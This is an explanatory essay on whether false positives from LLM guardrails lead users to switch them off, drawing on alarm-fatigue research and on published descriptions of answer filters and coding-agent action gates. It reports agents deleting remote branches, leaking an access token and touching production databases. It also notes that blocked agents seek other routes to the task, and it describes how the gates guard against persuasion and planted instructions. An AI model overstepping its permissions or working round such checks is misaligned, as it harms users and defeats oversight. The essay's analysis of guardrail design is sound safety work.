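# Do false positives make users disable LLM guardrails, and how should thresholds allow for it?

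## Guardrails, false positives, and the terms use, misuse, disuse and abuse

A guardrail is an automatic check, separate from the AI model, that can block, reroute or hold a request, an answer or an action. Companies put guardrails around large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, to stop people from using the models for harm and to stop the models from doing damage by mistake. Guardrails let some harmful things through and block some harmless ones, which are called false positives. Research on alarms suggests that people who get many false alarms come to ignore the system or turn it off, which can leave them less protected than a more lenient system would. How far this finding applies to LLM guardrails depends a good deal on the kind of guardrail and on who can turn it off.

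techtipsy's *Fuck your AI safeguards* (2026), a blog post by a senior product engineer, describes one such block. The engineer was using Claude Code, an agent from the AI company Anthropic that reads files, edits code and runs commands by itself, and asked it to look for easy security improvements in the engineer's own product. It found an oversight that a one-line change would fix. When the engineer accepted the suggestion, a safeguard stopped the work.

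The engineer could not turn the safeguard off but had several other options. Anthropic runs an exemption scheme, the Cyber Verification Program, but the engineer objected to waiting several business days, providing an ID or passport, losing any data-retention exemption, and possibly being refused anyway. An older Claude model was also available, though the engineer said it too tries to prevent this sort of work. The engineer's post also mentions open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, in versions modified to remove the tendency to refuse, but it describes these as what criminals use. An engineer can also always type one line by hand.

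### Answer filters and action gates

The safeguard in that story was an answer filter, a guardrail that the provider runs to stop harmful use of its model. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* describes the version on two of the company's most capable public models, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. Classifiers, programs that sort items into categories, check every request and everything else the model reads: memory, files, web search results and content from connected services. Text that the user never typed can therefore trigger a block. The filter covers offensive cybersecurity, a large part of biology with both peaceful and dangerous uses, a narrow set of work on building frontier LLMs, and "distillation", meaning attempts to extract the model's capabilities or reasoning.

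Such a filter mostly protects people outside the conversation. Anthropic says it worries that users could use these models for large cyberattacks or bioweapons. The distillation block protects Anthropic's own product. An honest user gets little direct benefit from the filter, though they may benefit as a member of the public.

Anthropic gives users a setting labelled "Switch models when a message is flagged". By default, a less capable model answers the blocked request, which is called fallback. Turning the setting off removes only the fallback and leaves the classifiers running, although users could easily mistake it for a way to turn them off. The conversation then pauses, and the user can edit the message or send it to a weaker model by hand. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* describes much the same arrangement for a less capable line of models.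 Users who want a looser filter have to apply for one. Anthropic's *Real-time cyber safeguards* describes three tiers of access for security work, and everyone admitted must still follow the company's usage policy.

An action gate is a guardrail on what a coding agent does on the user's machine or accounts. The simplest kind is the permission prompt, which holds a command until the user approves it. Newer gates give that decision to a classifier. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) describes one such gate. In auto mode, Claude Code may read files and edit them inside the project folder without further checks, while shell commands, web requests and most other actions go to a classifier. The classifier receives only the user's messages and the agent's commands. Anthropic removes the agent's own prose so that the agent cannot persuade the classifier to approve a command,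 and the results of earlier commands because an attacker may have planted instructions in them.

The gate mostly guards against damage to the user. Anthropic's internal log of such incidents includes an agent that deleted remote branches of code after misreading an instruction, one that uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster, and one that attempted migrations on a production database. Colleagues and customers can be harmed too, but the person or company running the agent usually suffers first. That same user can remove the gate with Claude Code's `--dangerously-skip-permissions` flag, which turns on bypass mode and lets the agent act without asking anyone. Anthropic has made the classifier the default on its individual and team plans (*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*), so many developers now encounter this gate without having chosen it.

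OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes a gate for its coding agent, Codex, in which a second agent reviews only actions that would cross the boundary of the sandbox, the closed-off area where Codex runs. This reviewer receives more than Anthropic's classifier does, including the agent's visible messages and the output of its tools. Users can approve a denied action for one retry, but the reviewer may deny it again. They can also write their own review policy, unless an employer's settings take precedence. Setting the approval policy to "never" stops these reviews, though the sandbox's limits are a separate setting.

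A developer who loses patience with an action gate can remove it in seconds and will bear most of the resulting risk. With an answer filter, the developer can only apply for an exemption or switch to another service, and any added risk falls mainly on strangers. The classic cockpit or car alarm is much more like an action gate, because the person who can ignore it is also among those it protects.

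### Counting the errors

A guardrail's decision to block or allow an action has four possible outcomes. Suppose a coding agent attempts 100,100 actions, 100 of them harmful, and the guardrail performs as Anthropic measured for auto mode, blocking 0.4% of harmless actions and missing 17% of harmful ones.

| | Blocked | Allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful actions | 83 (true positives) | 17 (false negatives) | 100 |
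| Harmless actions | 400 (false positives) | 99,600 (true negatives) | 100,000 |
| Total | 483 | 99,617 | 100,100 |

The false positive rate is the share of harmless items that the guardrail blocks, in this example 400 out of 100,000, or 0.4%. The catch rate, which statisticians call recall or the true positive rate, is the share of harmful items that it blocks, here 83%. The false negative rate is one minus the catch rate. The base rate is the share of all items that are harmful, here about 0.1%. Precision is the share of blocks that are correct, here 83 out of 483, or roughly 17%, so about five out of six blocks are mistakes even though the guardrail blocks only one harmless item in 250.

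The base rate in the table is invented, but the other figures are real. Anthropic measured the false positive rate on 10,000 actions from its own employees' sessions, and those employees may not work the way other developers do. The miss rate is less certain because it comes from only 52 harmful actions. The true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

Precision depends heavily on the base rate. If *b* is the base rate, *c* the catch rate and *f* the false positive rate, then

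precision = *bc* / (*bc* + (1 − *b*)*f*).

If there are 1,000 harmful actions among the same 100,000 harmless ones, about two thirds of the blocks are correct. With 10 harmful actions, about 2% are, even though the classifier hasn't changed. *Alarm Effectiveness in Driver-centered Collision-Warning Systems* describes the same problem in cars. Crashes are so rare that most alarms will be false, even from a sensitive system with few false alarms per hour of driving. Users never observe the false positive rate directly, but they do notice how many of the blocks they see are wrong.

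A further difficulty with answer filters is that providers do not always count errors as users would. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* treats a false positive as a classifier firing on "out-of-scope" content, meaning topics the company did not intend to cover. But Anthropic deliberately makes the scope wide, so a toxicologist's ordinary research question may fall inside it. The company would not count blocking that question as an error, even though the question was harmless. Such deliberate blocks of probably harmless requests form a safety margin. A study of how users react should count them as false positives, because the toxicologist loses the answer either way.

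Many classifiers give each item a score, and the guardrail blocks items that score above a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more harmful items but also blocks more harmless ones. If the classifier is an LLM that answers yes or no, the wording of its instructions can have the same effect. Auto mode has two stages, and the instructions for the first tell the model to "err on the side of blocking". On its own, that stage misses 6.6% of harmful actions and blocks 8.5% of harmless ones. For the actions in the table, it would catch 93 harmful actions and block 8,500 harmless ones, a precision of about 1%. The second stage re-examines the flagged actions, this time reasoning at length before it answers. It can release actions but cannot block new ones, so it can only reduce the shares of harmful and harmless actions blocked. In the example, it removes 8,100 wrong blocks and lets ten more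 harmful actions through.

Engineers draw this trade-off as a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, which plots the catch rate (vertical axis) against the false positive rate (horizontal axis) at each threshold. A guardrail that blocks nothing sits at the bottom left corner, one that blocks everything sits at the top right, and random guessing gives the straight line between them. Better classifiers have curves that bend further toward the top left. Changing the threshold moves a guardrail along its curve, but raising the curve requires a better classifier. Auto mode's second stage does some of both, since it is more lenient and also reasons more. When Anthropic replaced a cybersecurity classifier on Fable 5, it acknowledged in *Redeploying Fable 5* that the stronger protection came with more flags on routine coding and debugging.

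The curve shows which combinations of errors are available, but not which one to choose. The point where the classifier does best on its own can be the wrong choice when a human works alongside it. According to *A Framework of Automation Use* (Dzindolet, Beck and colleagues, 2001), Robert Sorkin and David Woods found in 1985 that the setting that gave the best performance for an automated aid did not give the best performance for the aid and its operator together.

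### Use, misuse, disuse and abuse

Parasuraman and Riley (1997), in *Humans and Automation*, introduced the standard terms for describing failures involving operators and automation. *Use* means voluntarily switching automation on or off. *Misuse* is over-reliance, which can lead people to stop monitoring the machine or to accept its bad decisions. For example, the crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty let the vessel drift off course for about a day after its automatic navigation failed, until it ran aground. *Disuse* is the neglect or underuse of automation, and they name false alarms as a common cause.

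*Abuse* occurs when designers and managers automate a function without due regard for the effect on the people who must work with it, leaving the operator whatever the machine doesn't do. An example would be a company that makes its coding agent ask permission for every command without considering whether anyone can read that many prompts. Parasuraman and Riley add that abuse can promote both misuse and disuse. They write that false alarms often lead to disuse because the people who set the balance between false alarms and missed events ignored the base rate. On this view, a developer who switches off a noisy gate may be reacting to someone else's mistake in choosing the threshold.

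Parasuraman and Riley use "misuse" to mean over-reliance on automation, but AI companies use it to mean harmful use. When Anthropic warns that people could misuse Fable 5, it means that they could use the model to do harm. "Over-reliance" and "harmful use" are clearer names for the two meanings. An answer filter exists to prevent harmful use, while a developer who stops checking an agent's work because a gate is running is over-relying on the gate.

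Dzindolet and colleagues define disuse more narrowly than "switching off", reserving the term for cases in which relying on the aid would have brought the operator a better result. Turning off a gate that blocks constantly and catches almost nothing is a sound decision, and a developer who runs an agent on a disposable machine with no secrets on it may lose little by doing without one. The number of people in bypass mode is therefore not a count of disuse. Disuse can also happen while the guardrail is still switched on. Anthropic reports that many Claude Code users set up blanket rules allowing any shell command, for convenience, and that auto mode drops the broadest of these because otherwise the classifier would never receive the most dangerous commands.

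Parasuraman and Riley list trust, mental workload and risk among the factors that govern use, and also discuss the operator's self-confidence. A developer with a deadline may approve prompts without reading them that they would otherwise read, and may leave a gate on for a production server but not for a toy project. Self-confidence matters because people compare the machine with themselves. In experiments that Dzindolet and colleagues describe, students searched slides for a camouflaged soldier, gave an answer and then saw an automatic detector's answer. Even among students who had learned that the detector did far better than they had, 81% chose to stake a small reward on their own answers. When students in a similar experiment saw the detector's answer first, over-reliance became the more common error. Parasuraman and Riley caution that these factors interact, and that people differ so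 much that it is hard to predict how any one person will use automation.

### From wrong blocks to lost protection

The alarm argument, applied to LLM guardrails, is that blocking harmless work makes users trust the guardrail less, so they neglect it or switch it off, and harmful actions then go through that it would have stopped. If each of these steps holds, a stricter guardrail can protect people less than a lenient one. Auto mode's first stage alone would catch 93% of harmful actions, compared with 83% for the full system, which wrongly blocks fewer actions. The first stage would lose that advantage if its extra wrong blocks led users to run about 11% of activity without it. This estimate assumes that everyone keeps the full system on and that the unguarded activity is as dangerous as the rest.

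A false positive may not lead a user to disable a guardrail. After a block in auto mode, the agent usually looks for another way to do the task without stopping to ask, so the user may hardly notice the mistake and have no reason to lose trust. A user may also lose trust in a guardrail but keep it on because an employer requires it.

The chain ends quite differently for answer filters. If the engineer with the one-line fix moves to an unguarded model, the filter still stops as many attacks as before, because the engineer was never going to launch one. Protection against harmful use falls only if people with harmful aims also leave, or if honest users' complaints push the provider to loosen the filter. The more immediate danger is that the engineer gives up and the security flaw stays in the product.

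## What alarm research found about false alarms and trust

The idea that false positives reduce users' trust in a guardrail comes from research on older warning systems, mostly in aircraft, control rooms and hospitals. The best-known finding is the cry-wolf effect, in which people who have had many false alarms respond slowly to later alarms or ignore them. The psychologist Shlomo Breznitz wrote a 1984 book about the effect, *Cry Wolf*. In his experiments, he warned people of an electric shock, canceled the shock and then warned them again, and the second warning frightened them less. Breznitz measured fear, and his volunteers had no alarm to respond to or turn off. Later researchers gave people a task and an unreliable alarm to help with it, and recorded what they did.

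### An operator and an alarm as two detectors

Much of this research uses signal detection theory, which can treat an alarm and its operator as two detectors in series. The alarm reads noisy data and sounds when the reading passes its threshold. The operator then looks at the situation, also through noisy evidence, and decides whether to act. Each detector has its own threshold and its own sensitivity, meaning how well it can tell danger from safety. If *c* is a detector's catch rate and *f* its false positive rate, then

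sensitivity *d′* = *z*(*c*) − *z*(*f*)

threshold *k* = −½ [*z*(*c*) + *z*(*f*)]

where *z* converts a proportion into a distance from the middle of the bell curve, in standard deviations. An alarm that catches 80% of faults and sounds for 40% of harmless events has a sensitivity of about 1.1 and a threshold of about −0.3. The minus sign means that it leans towards sounding.

An operator who acts only after an alarm can dismiss false alarms but cannot catch a danger that the alarm missed. The share of dangers that the alarm and operator catch together is therefore the alarm's catch rate multiplied by the share of true alarms that the operator acts on. As an invented example, suppose the alarm catches 80% of faults and the operator acts on 90% of the true alarms, so together they catch 72%. A designer then lowers the threshold so that the alarm catches 95%, but the operator, tired of the extra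 false alarms, acts on only 70% of the true ones. Together they now catch 66.5% of faults.

Operators also have a good statistical reason to doubt an alarm that is usually wrong. If *p* is the alarm's precision, an operator trying to minimize mistakes should act only when what they see is more than (1 − *p*)/*p* times as likely in a real emergency as in a false alarm. At a precision of 90%, that ratio is one ninth, so the operator should act unless their own evidence strongly suggests a false alarm. At 10%, it is nine, so they need strong evidence of danger before acting. The required ratio is lower if a missed emergency is worse than a needless response. If it is nine times as bad, an operator whose alarm has a precision of 10% should act whenever what they see is more likely in an emergency than in a false alarm.

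Sorkin and Woods (1985), in *Systems with Human Monitors*, analysed a model of this kind in which the alarm's errors and the operator's partly overlap. They found that the pair's performance depends heavily on how well the alarm's threshold fits the operator's way of monitoring, and that designers could gain a lot by setting the threshold to suit the operator's workload. Wickens and Colcombe (2007), in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, conclude from the same analysis that a person with an alarm may outperform a person alone only if the alarm's false alarm rate is fairly low.

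Real operators do not adjust as well as the model's ideal operator. *Identifying Inefficient Strategies in Automation-Aided Signal Detection* (2022) describes earlier evidence for a "sluggish" strategy, in which people move their threshold in the direction the aid suggests, but not far enough to get the aid's full benefit.

### How people respond to alarms that are often false

Getty, Swets and colleagues (1995), in *System Operator Response to Warnings of Danger*, gave people a tracking task and paid them for tracking accurately and for responding quickly to warnings. As the share of true warnings fell, people responded more slowly. Most responses were still quick when 39% of the warnings were true, but most were slow at 25%. Getty and colleagues concluded that these strategies were close to the best available, given the experiment's rewards. The slow responses were therefore partly a sensible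 choice to continue with the tracking task.

In *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995) gave 138 students a demanding task and interrupted them with alarms, of which 25%, 50% or 75% were true. About 90% of the students matched their response rate to the alarm's precision, so when a quarter of the alarms were true, they answered roughly a quarter of them. Psychologists call this probability matching. The other 10% or so answered all the alarms or none.

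Probability matching makes a person right less often than the best fixed response if they cannot tell true alarms from false ones. When 75% of alarms are true, a person who answers all of them is right 75% of the time, while one who matches by answering a random 75% is right only 62.5% of the time (0.75² + 0.25²). When 25% are true, ignoring every alarm is right 75% of the time and matching is again right 62.5% of the time, but matching catches a quarter of the real emergencies and ignoring every alarm catches none. Which strategy is better depends on how much worse a missed emergency is than a wasted response.

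Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014), in *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*, ran four experiments with 256 people to find out when people ignore alarms altogether. Students inspected containers in a simulated chemical plant while doing arithmetic for another part of the job. In every group, the alarm sounded for 80% of bad containers and 40% of good ones. Only the number of bad containers changed, so the share of alarms that were correct (the alarm's precision) ranged from 10% in one group to 90% in another. The researchers told the students the exact error rates after a practice session.

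In the first experiment, students could not check whether an alarm was true. By the second half, the group whose alarms were true 10% of the time answered only about 16% of them, while the groups at 70% and 90% answered nearly all of them. Of the 35 students whose alarms were true half the time or less, 16 ignored more than nine out of ten, 16 answered some and ignored others, and three answered nearly every one. The scoring penalised a missed fault and a needless response equally, so ignoring the alarm was often the best way to score points. Ignoring alarms also left more time for the arithmetic, and students whose alarms were less often true did somewhat better at it.

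The second experiment let students check the container, which took about eight seconds, during which they could not do arithmetic. Cry-wolf behaviour almost disappeared. Even when 90% of alarms were false, students checked most of them, and none of the students with the two least precise alarms ignored more than nine out of ten. Checking left less time for arithmetic, and students whose alarms had a precision of 50% or less averaged about 61 correct arithmetic orders, compared with 75 in the first experiment. A third experiment nearly doubled the time for a check, to 14 seconds, and students checked only slightly less.

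Workload mattered more. In the fourth experiment, checking again took about eight seconds, but students also had a third task. The group whose alarms had a precision of 10% now ignored most of them, and three of its 12 members ignored more than 90%. At a precision of 30%, most students still checked. A developer who can read the command that an action gate has held has something like the option students had in the second experiment, but the fourth is a better guide if that developer is supervising several agents before a deadline.

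The chemical-plant story may have made these students more careful than people usually are, since they tried much harder to avoid missing faults than the scoring required. They also worked for less than about an hour, not for months. Still, the experiments suggest that false alarms do less damage when people can easily check whether an alarm is false. When checking is impossible and misses are much worse than false alarms, Manzey and colleagues recommend clear orders to respond to every alarm. Airline pilots already have such orders for the system that warns them of an imminent collision.

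### Compliance and reliance

Joachim Meyer, a researcher at Ben-Gurion University, proposed in the early 2000s that people trust an alarm in two separate ways. *Compliance* is acting when the alarm sounds, and *reliance* is taking no precautions while it is silent. With an action gate, compliance would mean accepting a block, and reliance would mean letting the agent work unwatched as long as the gate lets its actions through. Reliance can be reasonable, and it becomes over-reliance only when the alarm misses too many real dangers to justify it.

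*On the Relation Between Reliance and Compliance* (Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler, 2012) sets out what this theory predicts. Compliance should depend on the alarm's precision, the share of alarms that signal real danger. Reliance should depend on its negative predictive value, the share of silences that are correct. False alarms should therefore reduce compliance without affecting reliance, and misses should reduce reliance without affecting compliance. If this is right, a developer annoyed by wrong blocks might start overriding them but would still trust the guardrail when it let something through.

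*On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (Dixon, Wickens and McCarley, 2006) tested the prediction on 32 students, who used a joystick to keep a drifting target centred while watching a hard-to-read gauge for failures. One group had no aid and another had a perfect one. The other two groups had aids that were right 60% of the time, one prone to false alarms and the other to misses. Over 80 trials, the false-alarm-prone aid caught all 40 failures but sounded in 32 of the 40 trials without one. The miss-prone aid gave no false alarms but caught only eight failures.

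Students whose aid was prone to false alarms took 1.9 seconds on average to report a failure, compared with 0.9 seconds for those whose aid was prone to misses and 0.8 seconds for those with no aid. They agreed with 93% of the true alarms and 35% of the false ones, so they were not ignoring the alarm, and they probably lost the time checking it. They also relied on the aid less. Even before any alarm or failure, they steered worse than students with a perfect aid or no aid, which suggests that they kept glancing at the gauge. Misses did not slow responses to the alarms that did sound.

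The students with the false-alarm-prone aid were slower than the unaided students and worse at telling failures from normal readings, so they would have done better without it. Switching it off would therefore not have been disuse as Dzindolet and colleagues define it.

Dixon and colleagues suggested that false alarms might damage trust in general because people notice them more readily than misses. Wiczorek and colleagues tried to remove that difference by giving feedback after each answer, which made both kinds of error visible. Sixty students looked for the digit 3 in blurred grids, with a red or green signal before each image. Raising the share of correct green signals from 75% to 95% made no clear difference to compliance with red signals. But when only 75% of red signals were correct, students did not rely on green signals at all, even though 90% of those were correct. They did rely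 on them when 95% of red signals were correct. One possible explanation is that people fear misses more than false alarms, and so stop relying on the absence of an alarm as soon as they doubt the system.

Other experiments had different results. Manzey and colleagues found no sign that false alarms reduced reliance. In their first experiment, students left containers alone when there was no alarm, even if most alarms were false. Wickens and Colcombe found that student pilots complied less with an alert that erred towards false alarms but flew better, perhaps because they no longer had to watch so closely for missed conflicts. That alert made four false alarms for every miss, and Wickens and Colcombe thought the trade-off worthwhile. However, theirs was a mild case, since almost three quarters of the alerts were true. False alarms seem to reduce compliance fairly consistently, while how much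 they reduce reliance varies with the task and the alarm.

### When an aid stops helping

In 2007 Christopher Wickens and Stephen Dixon tried to find the accuracy below which an automated aid does more harm than good. According to *Separation Management* (Rein, Masalonis and colleagues, 2012), they took 35 comparisons from 16 experiments, scored each by whether people did significantly better or worse with the aid than without it, and fitted a line relating the scores to the aid's accuracy. The line crossed zero at an accuracy of 70%, with a 95% confidence interval from 63% to 77%. Researchers and designers often quote a minimum accuracy of about 70% or 75% based on this work.

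Rein and colleagues redid the analysis for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which wanted to know whether to show controllers more warnings of possible conflicts between aircraft. They used 34 comparisons from 12 experiments and measured the size of each effect as well as its direction. They estimated the crossing point at 65%, with a much wider interval of 39% to 72%. Only two of the 12 experiments showed any harm from an aid, and both came from the same research group using similar flying tasks. Without those two, there would have been no crossing point to estimate. They also found no dependable link between benefit and either precision or the false alarm rate. More accurate aids helped more, but the evidence for a particular cut-off is weak.

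The cut-off would be of little use for LLM guardrails anyway, because "accuracy" here means the share of all decisions that are correct, including every harmless event that the aid rightly ignores. When danger is rare, those events account for most of the correct decisions. In the example from the previous section, auto mode is right on 99.6% of actions, although five out of six of its blocks are wrong. A gate that blocked nothing would be right on 99.9%. Rein and colleagues had the same problem with the FAA's conflict detector, which comfortably passed their test if they counted all the aircraft pairs it had correctly ignored, and failed if they counted none.

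The laboratory results are also hard to apply to guardrails because the events guardrails look for are rare. In the experiments by Dixon, Wiczorek and their colleagues, half of the trials contained something to detect. Manzey's group tested rare faults, but their alarm was so crude that low precision always came with frequent false alarms. At a precision of 10%, the error rates imply about 38 false alarms for every 100 containers, compared with about seven at a precision of 90%. The students may have given up on the alarm because it was usually wrong or because it went off so often. Auto mode, in the earlier example, is usually wrong when it blocks, but it wrongly blocks only 0.4 of every 100 actions. If the frequency of false alarms matters more than precision, developers may tolerate auto mode much better than the students tolerated their alarm.

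### Air traffic controllers and the missing cry-wolf effect

Air traffic control offers a better test, because the alerts warn of rare dangers and the controllers are experts who work with them every day. In *False alerts in air traffic control conflict alerting system*, Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009) examined aircraft tracks and controllers' actions around 495 alerts of possible mid-air conflicts. Of these, 45% were false, with rates ranging from 28% to 58%. Controllers at centres with more false alerts left more alerts unanswered, but there was no evidence that they ignored true alerts or responded to them late. *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control* (2009), a conference paper by largely the same team on five facilities, also found no link between false alerts and aircraft coming too close to each other.

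Air traffic controllers had often dealt with a conflict before the alert sounded. They watch the traffic themselves, so they can usually judge an alert from what they already know. *The Complexity of Signal Detection* (Allendoerfer, Friedman-Berg and Pai, 2008) describes controllers who act without waiting for an alert and others who wait for more information after receiving one, so a late response in a log can be a sign of good judgement.

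This is strong evidence that experienced people can tolerate a high share of false alarms when they understand the situation well, but weaker evidence about people who do not. Wickens and colleagues found that controllers depended more on the alert, and complied with it less, when conflicts were hard to picture. A developer reading an unfamiliar shell command may be in that position. The false alert rate in the study was also well below the 83% in the auto mode example.

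*The Impacts of Systematic False Alarms on Air Traffic Controllers' Situation Awareness* (Diack, Blundell and Li, 2024) examined 315 conflict alerts from West African upper airspace over 11 months, about one a day. Expert reviewers found that 313 were false, in most cases because the software had combined radar and satellite-based position reports badly and mistaken one aircraft for two. In a survey of 26 controllers, 19 said they analysed a false alert before acknowledging it, and seven said they inhibited the alerts because there were so many. No incident occurred during the 11 months.

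The survey is small and relies on controllers' self-reports, and "inhibit" could mean anything from suppressing one alert to turning off the whole function. Still, it is one of the few studies here that covered something close to switching an alarm off. It suggests that some people may silence even infrequent alerts if nearly all of them are wrong, although almost three quarters of these controllers kept checking.

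### Silenced alarms in trains, aircraft and hospitals

The best-known cases of people disabling alarms come from accident investigations. In January 1987, Conrail locomotives ran past a stop signal near Chase, Maryland, and into the path of an Amtrak passenger train. Sixteen people died. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that tape had muffled the warning whistle in the leading Conrail cab. Robert Sorkin discussed the crash in a 1988 letter to an acoustics journal, "Why are people turning off our alarms?", and pointed to false alarms as one reason.

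Chase is an imperfect example of the cry-wolf effect. The whistle sounded whenever the signal display in the cab changed to a more restrictive one, so many of its warnings would have been correct but redundant for an attentive engineer. The investigators also concluded that marijuana had impaired the engineer. Still, the crash shows that people will physically disable a warning device that irritates them, and that correct alarms can be irritating too.

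The US Federal Aviation Administration inhibited the minimum safe altitude warning system at Guam across nearly all of the area it covered because of nuisance alerts. The ground-based system was meant to alert controllers when an aircraft was too low. In 1997, while the system was inhibited, Korean Air Flight 801 hit a hill while approaching the airport at night, killing 228 people. The National Transportation Safety Board put most of the blame on the crew's handling of the approach but listed the inhibited system as a contributing factor. The board estimated that a working system would have alerted the controller about a minute before the crash.

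Allendoerfer, Friedman-Berg and Pai (2008), in *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments*, estimated that 91% of minimum safe altitude warnings in American en route centres were unnecessary, as were 61% of those in the facilities that handle aircraft near airports. At Guam, controllers would have heard the alert and passengers needed it, but other people removed the protection. An employer that turns off a gate for all its developers would be making a similar decision.

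Hospitals have the problem on a larger scale. Monitors sound when a patient's heart rate, breathing or blood oxygen reading leaves a set range, often because the patient has moved or a sensor has slipped. Nurses and doctors call it "alarm fatigue" when so many alarms sound that staff miss them, respond late or turn them off. In 2013, the Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, cited estimates that 85% to 99% of alarms needed no clinical action. Over about three and a half years, it had received 98 reports of alarm-related events, 80 of which ended in death. Contributing factors included alarms that staff had wrongly turned off, bad settings and alarms that nobody could hear.

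We know from these cases that people do switch alarms off and that the results can be fatal, but not how often it happens. Investigators look at alarms after a disaster, not on the many days when someone silenced one and nothing went wrong. The laboratory experiments have proper comparison groups, but they mostly measured how fast and how often people responded and how well they did their other work. Participants in the studies by Manzey, Dixon and Wiczorek could ignore the alarm but not turn it off.

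The difference matters more for guardrails than for alarms. An alarm only gives a warning, so a person who does nothing loses its protection. A guardrail that blocks a command keeps it blocked until the developer takes a step such as approving the command without reading it or turning on bypass mode. Bypass mode removes correct blocks as well as wrong ones, whereas someone who ignores most alarms may still notice the one that matters. The laboratory experiments never gave participants the choice to bypass a guardrail, so nobody can work out from them how many false positives it takes before a user does.

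## How often LLM guardrails block harmless work

The alarm experiments did not settle whether people give up on an alarm because it is usually wrong or because it goes off so often. An LLM guardrail may block very rarely and still be wrong nearly every time it does. Companies and researchers mostly publish a different figure, the false positive rate, which is the share of harmless items that the guardrail blocks. To work out how often a user is blocked and how often those blocks are wrong, one also has to know how rare harmful items are and how many items the guardrail checks.

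### Why most blocks can be wrong

In *Alarm Effectiveness in Driver-centered Collision-Warning Systems* (1997), Parasuraman, Hancock and Olofinboba argued that when danger is rare, even an accurate collision alarm will usually be wrong when it sounds. Wickens and Colcombe add that designers who want few misses must accept even more false alarms.

Rearranging the earlier formula for precision, with base rate *b*, catch rate *c* and false positive rate *f*, gives

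wrong blocks per correct block = (*f* / *c*) × (1 − *b*) / *b*

The first part, *f* / *c*, depends only on the gate, and the rest is the number of harmless actions for each harmful one. Auto mode blocks 0.4% of harmless actions and 83% of harmful ones, so its *f* / *c* is about 1/208. It makes 4.8 wrong blocks for each correct one if one action in 1,000 is harmful, and 48 if one in 10,000 is. These ratios match the precisions of about 17% and 2% in the earlier example. Roughly one action in 200 would have to be harmful for half the blocks to be correct.

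Reducing false positives raises the share of correct blocks more than catching more harmful actions does. If one in 1,000 actions is harmful, catching every harmful action would raise that share only from 17% to 20%, while halving the false positive rate instead would raise it to 29%. If one in 10,000 is harmful, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.008%, or one in 12,000 harmless actions, before half the blocks were correct.

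The base rate of harmful actions by coding agents is uncertain. Anthropic's 52 harmful test actions cannot be used to estimate it, because the company chose them from sessions in which an employee had denied the action or someone had flagged it afterwards.

Benchmarks can make precision look far better than it would be in use, because they include so many harmful items. *TRACE* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared 18 guard models, which are LLMs trained to label text as safe or unsafe. PolyGuard-8B, which had the best balance of errors on prompts, had a precision of 92%, but 57% of the test prompts were unsafe. If only one prompt in 1,000 were unsafe and the model's error rates stayed the same, its precision would be about 1%.

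### False blocks over a session

A coding agent may take hundreds of actions in one sitting, so a small error rate per action adds up. If each harmless action has the same chance *f* of a false block, independently of the others, then the share of sessions with at least one false block among *n* checked actions is

1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*

At a false positive rate of 0.4%, and if errors are independent, the classifier would block at least one harmless action in 33% of sessions with 100 checked actions, 55% of those with 200 and 87% of those with 500. These counts include only actions that reach the classifier, so a session with 100 checked actions may contain many more in total.

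The 0.4% is an estimate based on about 40 false blocks in Anthropic's sample of 10,000 actions, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.3% to 0.5%. At those rates, between 26% and 39% of 100-action sessions would have a false block. Anthropic published the figure in March 2026 for a classifier running on its Sonnet 4.6 model, and later versions of the gate may have different error rates.

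False blocks are probably not independent of one another. An agent often repeats similar commands, and after a block it may try a close variant of the same command. The classifier also rereads the user's earlier messages each time, so if it misjudges what the user has authorised, it may repeat the error. By default, it treats only the agent's working repository as trusted. A developer whose company keeps its data in an outside storage service might therefore meet the same false block repeatedly until someone adds the service to the settings.

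Such clustering distributes false blocks unevenly without changing their average number. Suppose 90% of developers have a false positive rate of 0.1% and the other 10% have a rate of 3.1%, for an average of 0.4%. Only about 18% of all 100-action sessions would contain a false block, compared with 33% if every developer had the 0.4% rate. But developers with the higher rate would have at least one false block in 96% of their sessions, and about three in a typical session.

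The rate can also vary greatly with the kind of task. BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* describes a 2026 stress test in which researchers gave Claude Code deliberately ambiguous tasks. Auto mode blocked 22 of 111 harmless actions, or 19.8%. Among the harmless actions that went to the classifier, the rate was 31.9%. The article is a second-hand summary, and the researchers chose tasks that would be hard to judge, so neither figure is a likely rate for everyday coding. They do show that the 0.4% figure is a poor guide for a developer whose instructions are often vague.

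### Measured rates in 2025 and 2026

Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, compared the guardrails of three large, unnamed cloud platforms in early 2025 (*How Good Are the LLM Guardrails on the Market?*). The researchers turned on every safety filter at its strictest level and sent 1,000 harmless prompts and 123 jailbreaks, which are prompts written to trick a model into giving a harmful answer.

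| | Harmless prompts blocked | Jailbreaks blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Platform 1 | 0.1% | 53% |
| Platform 2 | 0.6% | 91% |
| Platform 3 | 13.1% | 92% |

These figures are for the filters on incoming prompts. Platform 3 blocked 125 more harmless prompts than Platform 2 and caught only two more jailbreaks. Of the 131 harmless prompts Platform 3 blocked, 95 were mathematics questions and 25 were requests to review code. The other two platforms blocked seven harmless prompts between them, all of them requests to review code.

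Unit 42 is part of a company that sells AI security products, and outsiders can't check its results without knowing which platforms it tested. The researchers finished before 10 March 2025, so the platforms have had well over a year to change their filters. Customers who chose a looser setting would also have seen fewer false blocks.

*TRACE* (Wu and colleagues, August 2026) tests mostly guard models that developers can download and run themselves. Its harmless prompts come from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, and its harmful ones come from a set of attacks. It also tests the guard models on answers written by four other models. PolyGuard-8B wrongly flagged 9.1% of safe prompts and missed 9.6% of unsafe ones. YuFeng-XGuard-8B, the best-balanced model on answers, wrongly flagged 14.8% of safe answers.

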